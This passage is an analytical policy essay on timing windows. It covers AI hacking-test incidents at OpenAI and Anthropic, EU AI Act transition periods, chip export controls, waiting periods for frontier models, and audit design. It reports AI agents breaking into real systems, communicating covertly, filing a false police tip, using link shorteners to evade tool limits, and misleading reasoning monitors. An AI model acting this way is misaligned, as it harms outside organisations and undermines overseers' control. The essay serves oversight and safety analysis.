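Other safeguards are harder to keep during tests, because instructions that make a model cautious might also make it look less capable than it is. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which is reassuring about ordinary use.

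These tests can't explain everything, because agents began leaving each other messages during training runs in May, and the research model was partly trained while the unintended message board and internet access existed. In a joint investigation with Redwood Research, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that by July, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating.

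### When the adversary is the system under test

The first condition for an exploitable window, that the adversary can predict it, hardly matters in these tests. A forger has to learn when a bank releases money, but testers run the model during the window and tell it to attack something, so it doesn't need to know that its safeguards are relaxed. Irregular or secret test dates might frustrate a human attacker but would make no difference here. The number of runs and the model's persistence matter much more.

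After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such case in 100,000 runs would be about 99 percent. The runs weren't independent, since all six cases occurred in environments built by the same outside partner. Even so, a company that tests on this scale has to plan for very rare behaviour.

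The models' persistence was important at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them would probably make the test safer, but a test with only tasks that earlier models could solve can't show when a new model has surpassed them. OpenAI is instead training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task seems impossible.

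Developers can train an AI model, an option banks don't have with forgers, and can also read much of the model's reasoning and rerun it from any point. Anthropic did this after incidents in which its prompts told models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The company then changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July, it had thought the models mostly mistook real targets for part of a simulation, and it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

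In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently on the real internet.

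Neither company has reported that a model waited for its safeguards to be removed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents also seem to have been focused on solving ExploitGym, though some of them neglected their own tasks to work for the group. If a future model learned to recognise such tests and save its harmful actions for them, the predictability of the tests would matter again.

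Anthropic took much longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. The earliest of the three dated from April, about three months before the review. In August the company found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A test that has nothing to do with hacking can still do harm outside the laboratory. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

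The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The dates don't show how much of that delay came before detection. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reported that the police called the behaviour "unacceptable". The tip did no damage, but the police had reason to object because a more convincing one could have wasted investigators' time or raised a family's hopes.

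Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that call, groups the company's findings into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

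Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The tip only partly fits this chapter's pattern, because the live internet connection created the risk, and a model doing ordinary web tasks would not normally need its refusals reduced. The tip also shows a limit to faster detection. Submitting a form takes seconds, so P is close to zero, and a monitor that alerts a person afterwards cannot prevent the harm. The developer has to block the action beforehand or make sure the form isn't real.

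Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Before that, the UK's AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

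Offline tests are safer but less realistic. Real websites change, break and contain things that no tester would think to invent. A developer that tests a model only on copies of sites may not see how the model acts on real ones until customers are using it.

### What the companies changed

The main remedies affect different parts of the timing condition:

| Company | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
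| OpenAI | Monitors read the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests and training that involve tools | Shorter detection time |
| OpenAI | Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Shorter response time |
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation between tests, internal systems and the internet | More time needed to get out |
| Anthropic | A classifier blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person | Stops the action before it happens |
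| Anthropic | No live internet in internal evaluations | Removes the real targets |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. An alert came 24 hours before the breach, so a pause within half an hour would have stopped the test at least 23 and a half hours before it happened. The same mistake could still happen if staff can dismiss an alert as a false alarm because the activity is part of a hacking test.

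Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested a new set of these monitors on its past incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless. The blocking classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* caught these behaviours reliably. It stops an action before the model can carry it out.

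A classifier of this kind can interfere with the measurement, since a legitimate attack on the intended target may look much like an attack on the test environment. If it wrongly ended 2 percent of legitimate attempts at ExploitGym's 898 tasks, testers would lose about 18 attempts, which they could check and repeat. This would be a minor problem unless the false alarms mainly affected the most inventive solutions, which are the most important ones to count.

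Anthropic has also set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a hacking task with no permitted solution, which checks whether a model stops or looks for a solution outside the permitted limits.

### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the intrusion but not the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the test continue, or the alert on 19 July.

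According to Redwood Research, the published text was redacted, and the investigators also corrected and edited it after feedback from OpenAI. They had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims. The account of how the agents behaved therefore has some independent support, but OpenAI is the main source for why it took so long to notice. CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

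Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

### Would it be safer to skip the tests?

Both companies argue that they need these tests to choose the right safeguards, and the case of Mythos Preview supports this argument. Anthropic restricted that model largely because tests had shown how well it could write exploits. Without the tests, the model would still have had this ability, and Anthropic might have released it to everyone and learned about the ability from the first attacks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach a similar level soon.

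The objection to these tests is that outsiders bear part of the risk. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the organisations that Claude broke into. The developer learns about its model and gets a safer product to sell, while outsiders may have to repair their servers. This is a strong argument for better containment and for telling victims quickly, but a weaker one against testing, because without testing the same outsiders would be exposed to attackers using a model whose capabilities nobody had measured.

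OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July, and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests three days later. If development continues during a pause in testing, models become more capable while nobody checks how dangerous they are. OpenAI reduced that risk by stopping work on the research model on 25 July and delaying its largest planned training run, which was still on hold in late August.

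## Start dates, transition periods and waiting periods in AI policy

OpenAI could pause its own training run immediately, but lawmakers usually give notice. Companies need time to learn what a new rule requires and change their products, and it would be unfair to punish someone for a sale that was legal when it was made. Most laws therefore have a transition period between the adoption of a rule and the date it starts to apply to everyone. Many also exempt products already on the market.

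With notice, people also know how long they have left to do what the rule will forbid. Suppose a company uses 100 chips a year, and the government announces that it will ban their sale in a year. If the company buys 100 chips as usual, the notice has delayed the ban's effect by a year. If it buys 400, it will have enough left for the first three years of the ban.

If a company carries on as before until a ban takes effect, it meets no less resistance in the meantime than it would have without the ban, so the delay only postpones protection. A transition period does more damage if the deadline makes people rush, for example by releasing a product before testing it properly.

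### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Some of the strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with amendments that entered into force six days before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for checking compliance made it harder than expected to comply.

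The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

Three groups of older products get special treatment. The first two rows below follow the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, and the third comes from the 2026 amendments.

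| Product | On the market before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task | 2 August 2025 | Two extra years, until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Exempt until their design changes significantly; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to add watermarks |

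The exemption for high-risk systems is the most valuable, because it has no end date for private users. In its amendments of November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the cut-off to the day the duties start. It also explained that one unit sold before the cut-off would exempt later units of the same type, as long as the design stayed the same. Under those terms, a company that sold its first copy of a recruitment program on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that launched a similar program two days later would have to meet all of them.

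The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. If a safety improvement counts as a significant change to the design, making that improvement brings the whole system under the Act. A hospital or employer may therefore keep using an older, less safe system longer than it otherwise would.

Developers of general-purpose models have a weaker incentive to release before the cut-off. They replace their models every few months, so few people will still be using a model from July 2025 when its two extra years run out. Two release dates also suggest that large developers didn't rush to beat the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the extension, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Either company could probably have released a few days earlier if it had badly wanted the extra time. The AI Act's window is therefore best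 described as a possible one that developers did not use.

Under the watermark extension, a system launched on 1 August 2026 had four months to comply, while one launched a day later had none. The extension has now expired.

### Postponed duties and delayed bans

The postponement may lead companies to prepare more slowly for the next deadline, in the hope that the EU will move it again, because those that had prepared for August 2026 spent their money early and those that had done nothing gained 16 months. The EU had a real difficulty, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist yet. But people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait another 16 months for the protection, and White & Case notes that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work companies have to do.

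The amendments also ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. That is about four months after the amendments entered into force.

Only some of the companies affected have a strong case for notice. The bans cover general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Such a provider may need months to filter its training data, teach the model to refuse and build classifiers. Someone who sells an app designed to undress people in photographs only has to stop selling it. The EU could have banned the purpose-built apps at once and given the general providers until December. The apps' makers still faced legal risk during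 the four months, because the same conduct may already break criminal law.

### Chips just below the limit

American export controls show what buyers and sellers do when they know a limit and have time to prepare. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of chips that reached a set level of processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

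Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. The following month, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a similar version of its faster H100.

Both chips were legal and still very useful for AI. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers designed their software to work around the chips' slower connections.

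In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on connection speed and relied on measures of processing power instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The window had been open for about a year. The 2022 rule had still kept Chinese companies from buying the A100 and H100, but it restricted them much less than the department had intended.

### Stocking up before new controls

Buyers also prepared for the revision. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia's chips for delivery in 2024. The rush was due partly to fear of new controls and partly to worldwide demand for AI chips after the launch of ChatGPT, so not all of the $5 billion was stockpiling. The chips also had to arrive before the new controls started, and most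 of the order was due after that, in 2024.

The department had planned to give 30 days' notice of the revision. Six days after announcing it, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-centre chips applied immediately. This eliminated most of the time available for last-minute shipments.

Buyers can also stockpile before a restriction is officially announced. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, were stockpiling the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need because they expected the United States to restrict it. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. The United States imposed the restrictions in December. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the companies had an obvious reason to stock up, since the United States had already tightened its chip controls once.

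Acting without notice also has drawbacks. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and parts it could no longer use. If a government does this often, companies will trust its limits less and may sell as much as they can while a product is still legal.

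### Anthropic's two waits

Legislators set start dates for rules, but an AI developer can also set a waiting period for its own models. Amodei proposed a waiting period in the November 2026 essay that announced Anthropic's pause on general release. He included it in an outline for American legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies and government power to block dangerous models.

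The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Developers already do this when, for example, they have a model write code that filters data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the work. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

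Under the proposal, a developer that has trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times interpreted the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

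Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company reassigned staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

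### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put both waits into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so small because the delay stops only one training run, while the rest of the company's research continues. Staff and existing models can keep looking for better training methods and testing them in small experiments. The run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January, so it should make up much of the lost time.

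The group expects more from the waiting periods, because they apply again to each new model:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so its effect would probably be smaller.

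In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They too used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for it.

They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose the old model makes research go twice as fast as it would with people alone, and the new one makes it go three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays the research by 20 days. If the new model made research go five times as fast, the delay would be 36 days. A wait therefore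 delays research most when each model is much better than the last.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude would delay people's loss of control by 84 days in total, assuming that six more generations come before that point and that all progress stops during each wait. He considers this hopelessly inadequate, even though he deliberately chose assumptions that favour Anthropic.

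Amodei has described six weeks as a very substantial delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him pointing out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can be about half of a three-month lead over a competitor and still hardly change the date on which somebody builds a dangerous model.

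The number of days gained is also an incomplete measure of the training delay's benefit, since the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. If the security repairs prevent the theft of a future model, the delay was worth far more than the three days gained. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 18,000 issues a thief could have used.

### Work that the wait doesn't cover

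Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts one use of a new model. The company can still use the model for safety tests, security work and its ordinary business. This avoids one problem with restricted releases, since the company's own defenders don't have to wait. But whether the wait applies depends on the purpose of the research, which is hard to check. If a new model speeds up the software that engineers use every day, the researchers who build the next model will benefit too.

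A waiting period that applies only to big improvements also has a threshold, and companies could stay below it. Suppose the rule covers any model that scores at least 10 points higher than the one before. A company could finish a model that scores 6 points higher, use it immediately, and then do the same with another that adds 6 more. It would gain 12 points without waiting, much as people have split up cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold.

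annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a remedy for this. Each new model would be compared with the last one to complete its wait. In the example, the second model is 12 points above that one, so it has to wait.

Her proposal also covers when the waiting period starts. A company might claim it finished training a model earlier than it did, so she would have the company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. For a fixed number of days after that, anyone using the copy could use it only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. If the company retrained the model after filing the fingerprint, the new copy would have a different fingerprint and need its own wait.

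She considered banning further training during the wait but decided against it, because a ban would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the ban, and the next training run could use them all at once. Without a ban, however, the model keeps getting more capable while testers examine an older copy.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a newly trained model might be able to counter a harmful one that is already causing damage. Without this exception, the waiting period could stop defenders from using the new model in time.

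### What rivals could do in the meantime

Anthropic's training delay looks like an opportunity for its competitors because it binds only Anthropic and lasts long enough to matter in a close race. But it was hard to predict, because Amodei announced it on 30 November, after part of it had passed, and gave only an earliest end date. A rival would also struggle to bring a large training run forward by several weeks at short notice. It is too early to know whether anyone has gained from the delay.

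OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American rival, had already delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies have acknowledged that such delays put them at some competitive disadvantage. A law that made every developer wait would remove much of that disadvantage within the United States.

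A 90-day wait would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is usually 6 to 12 months at most. In the worst case, a single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, though research continues during the wait. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls to slow China down. His answer therefore relies partly on the kind of rule that buyers of the A800 and H800 got around for a year.

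Lifland accepts the first part of the argument but thinks the lead is far too short. His group thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead could last. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

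Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do. They disagree mostly about how dangerous the next few models are. A unilateral stop mainly hands the lead to someone else if the danger is moderate, but who leads matters much less if the danger is as great as Häggström thinks.

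### Should the public have the model during the wait?

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would also bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Millions of users would then have time to find problems that the company's testers had missed, and governments would see what the most advanced models can do.

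One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that if a company can't control a model well enough to release it to the public, it certainly shouldn't let the model build a more powerful one. This is persuasive for models that might act against their developers, but less so for misuse, because a company's own researchers are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, while a few members of the public might.

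A public release would also help rivals during the wait, because they could use the model for their own AI research while its developer was not allowed to. Patel suggests that the released version might refuse such requests, but competitors could still use its other answers for distillation.

Under his rule, the length of the wait would also depend on the company's safeguards. If the rule applied to Anthropic now, no model covered by the company's pause on general release could help build a successor until at least 90 days after the pause ended.

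## How to test an AI policy for windows before it takes effect

Slovakia's election moratorium had a start time that anyone could look up, and curl announced two weeks ahead that it would take no reports in July. A careful reader could have found both windows before they opened. A company or regulator can search its own draft rules in the same way, while they are still cheap to change. The search has seven steps:

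1. Draw the rule as a timeline.
2. Mark who is silent, slow, exempt or unprotected at each point.
3. Estimate how long an attack, its detection and the response would take.
4. Ask a separate team to plan an attack from the published rule, and let it wait for the best moment.
5. Run a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident.
6. Measure real detection times with harmless planted incidents.
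7. Decide in advance what would make the company revise the rule.

### An invented policy

Suppose a company called Alder sells access to an AI model that is good at programming. A filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and a monitor flags accounts that behave suspiciously. Alder drafts four rules:

- Every change to the filter goes to 10 percent of accounts first and to the rest five days later, in case it blocks honest work.
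- A person must review a flagged account before Alder suspends it. Alder promises a decision within 48 hours, and the account keeps working until then.
- Each account can make 500 requests a day.
- When someone reports a way past the filter, Alder keeps it secret for 30 days. In that time it may release a fix, but it may not warn customers or switch off the affected feature, because either could give attackers a clue.

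The adversary is a criminal group that wants to search hospitals' software for flaws. One search takes 6,000 requests, and the group has 20 accounts. All the figures about Alder are invented.

### Drawing and marking the timeline

Alder's staff first draw what happens after a researcher reports a way past the filter:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the fault |
| 1 | Alder confirms it |
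| 6 | The fix is ready and goes to 10 percent of accounts |
| 11 | The fix reaches all accounts |
| 30 | The secrecy period ends |

Then they note whom each rule affects and how. Alder and the researcher stay silent for 30 days. The reviewers can take up to 48 hours to handle each flagged account. The criminal group can in effect avoid the usage limit, since its 20 accounts can make 10,000 requests a day. The hospitals are unprotected as long as any of those accounts still has the old filter.

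That last mark shows how a staged rollout of a misuse filter differs from one of a browser update. Each stage of a browser update protects the people who install it, but an attacker blocked by a new misuse filter can switch to an account that still has the old one. When Alder's fix goes to 10 percent of accounts, the group loses two of its 20 accounts on average and keeps using the other 18. Even if the first stage covered 90 percent of accounts, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 still had the old filter, though the usage limit would then slow the group down a lot.

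The window in the 30-day secrecy period is the 10 days between day 1 and day 11, when Alder could switch off the affected feature if its own rule allowed it. Secrecy does no harm before then, because Alder can't act on a report it hasn't confirmed, or afterward, because the fault no longer works. Only a group that has found the fault for itself can use this window.

### Estimating the times

For the review queue, the staff use the timing condition, P > D + H + R. Suppose the group's requests look harmless one at a time, so the filter lets them through, but the monitor detects the pattern after 2 hours (D). The review takes 48 hours (H) and suspending the accounts takes 1 hour (R), so D + H + R is 51 hours.

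With one account, a search would take 12 days (P), and Alder would suspend the account long before that. With 20 accounts, it takes 14.4 hours, so the group can finish three before Alder stops it. Without the review, Alder would stop the group after 3 hours, about a fifth of the way through its first search. The people who wrote the review rule may have thought 48 hours was safe because of the usage limit, which is a good reason to draw all the rules on one timeline.

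| Window | Length | Searches the group can finish in it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy period, including the rollout | 10 days | 15 |
| Rollout alone | 5 days | 7 |
| Review queue | 48 hours | 3 |

### Changing one rule

The secrecy period has the largest window, so Alder changes that rule. The new rule lets Alder switch off the affected feature for everyone as soon as it has confirmed a report, while still keeping the method secret. This closes the 10-day window and the rollout window inside it. A group that already knows the fault can finish one search between the report and the switch-off, instead of 17 between the report and the end of the rollout. The review queue is now the largest window.

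The drawback is that honest customers lose a feature for 10 days whenever someone finds a fault in it. Alder could instead leave the feature on and shorten the rollout from five days to one. That would cut the window to 6 days, still enough for nine searches, but customers would lose only some protection against a faulty filter. The shorter rollout might suit minor faults.

The new rule also needs testing, because an adversary might trigger the switch-off on purpose. A competitor who knew of three genuine faults could report them one after another and keep the feature off for a month. Requiring Alder to confirm each report screens out false reports but doesn't prevent this tactic, because the faults are real.

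### When would an attacker wait?

The separate team should know only what an outsider could find out. It shouldn't include the people who drafted the rule, because they may read it as they meant it rather than as they wrote it. Alder's team plans to open its accounts months ahead, use them normally, and start on a Friday afternoon before a holiday.

Whether real attackers would be so patient depends on what they might lose by waiting. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker's choice between using a secret way into a target's computers now and saving it for later. The stakes vary from year to year, and the attacker knows this year's but not next year's. The method's persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if it isn't used now, and its stealth is the chance that it will still work if it is.

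The attacker picks a threshold and strikes whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they reach it in a given year, A the average stakes when they do, w the discount on next year's gains, K persistence and S stealth. The value of the method, V, is then

V = q(A + wSV) + (1 − q)wKV

The first part covers striking now and perhaps again later, and the second covers waiting. In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes at 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and stealth is half of persistence:

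| Persistence | Value if the attacker strikes at any stakes | Value if the attacker waits for 4 or more | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.66 | 2.68 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.69 | 4 |

An attacker whose method will probably stop working soon should use it at once, even for a small gain. Waiting makes more sense when the method is likely to keep working if unused, when using it is likely to expose it, or when the stakes are rarely high but sometimes very high. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability from quiet periods, since an attacker may be saving a method for a better moment.

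The researchers compared the model with four real cases. Three fit, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The fourth did not fit, because China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010 over a detained ship's captain, and under the model it should have waited for something more important. Since the researchers chose and scored the cases themselves, the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

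AI has probably lowered persistence, one of the paper's inputs. The paper put it close to 1 for browser flaws because other people had rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of them in three years. By 2026, Linux maintainers were seeing duplicate reports within days. If faults in AI filters are also rediscovered that quickly, a group that knows of one should use it soon, and Alder has less reason to fear that the group will hold it for months until a holiday. But the group loses little by waiting if its plan depends on a slow review queue, because the queue will still be there next month.

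### The inspection game

Alder's team could plan around the reviewers because it knew when they would be slow. Random checks are harder to plan around, and a company can use simple game theory to work out how many it needs.

Suppose a business customer is tempted to resell its access to the model. It gains G if Alder misses the violation and loses F if Alder catches it. If Alder audits the customer with probability p on any given day, and an audit always finds a violation, the customer's expected gain from reselling that day is

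(1 − p)G − pF

This is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + F). With G = 1 and F = 9, that is 0.1, so a 10 percent chance of an audit makes reselling pointless. With 500 business customers, Alder would need about 50 audits a day. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for arms control.

Now suppose Alder does the same number of audits on a published calendar, auditing each customer every tenth day. The customer obeys the rule on audit days. On the other nine days p is zero, so no penalty, however heavy, deters the customer, who gains 1 each day by breaking the rule, or 9 in all.

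A fixed quota can also open a window. If Alder audits each customer exactly once every ten days, a customer who has just been audited knows there won't be another audit until the next ten days begin. A formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) yields the best schedule against a customer who counts audits. With the same G and F, and a customer who plans a single violation, Alder should pick each of the first nine days with a chance of 1 in 19 and the last day with a chance of 10 in 19. If Alder commits to this schedule, the customer does no better by violating before the audit than by waiting for it. But there is still a 9 in 19 chance that the audit comes before the last day, leaving the customer unaudited for the rest of the period. Alder can avoid a quota by making a separate draw every day, with a 10 percent chance of an audit each time. The number of audits would then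 vary, so Alder would need spare staff for busy days.

The result depends heavily on F. A business may lose a valuable contract, but a criminal with a throwaway account loses only the price of a new account. If F is 0.1 instead of 9, the required chance of an audit rises from 10 percent to 91 percent. Random audits would therefore do little to stop the group that wants to search hospitals' software.

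### Evidence from random patrols and inspections

The United States has a published inspection calendar much like the one in the example. Many of its air-quality monitors measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution near these monitors was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7 percent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day. The agency had reasons for its calendar, since daily monitoring cost about twice as much per site and a random schedule would have been harder to administer.

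Two randomised trials compared predictable checks with unpredictable ones. In one, police in Rajasthan, India, either moved drink-driving checkpoints among three places or kept them in the best one. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, found that moving the checkpoints cut night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

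The other trial took place in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, every September. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) found that unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points. Inspections on a regular schedule reduced it by 6 points, which could be chance. Visiting twice a week seemed to work less well than visiting once, though that difference could be chance too. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that sellers learned from each visit where inspectors looked, and some began to hide the fish or pass it off as frozen. If a company audits at random times but always checks the same thing, its customers may likewise learn what to hide.

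The evidence from Los Angeles airport is better known but weaker. Its police used to choose the locations of their road checkpoints by hand and never used the same one two days running, so anyone who saw a checkpoint knew that road would be clear the next day. In 2007 they began using a program that randomizes checkpoint schedules while giving more weight to important targets. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain et al., 2010) reports that checkpoints detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the program.

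The number of checkpoints also changed over that time, so the program may not have caused the rise in detections. Detections are also an odd measure of deterrence, because successful deterrence should eventually reduce them. The researchers decided against a controlled trial, partly because everything else at the airport would have had to stay the same for months. In their simulations, three dog teams placed by the program did better than six placed uniformly at random. But the simulated attackers behaved according to the program's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

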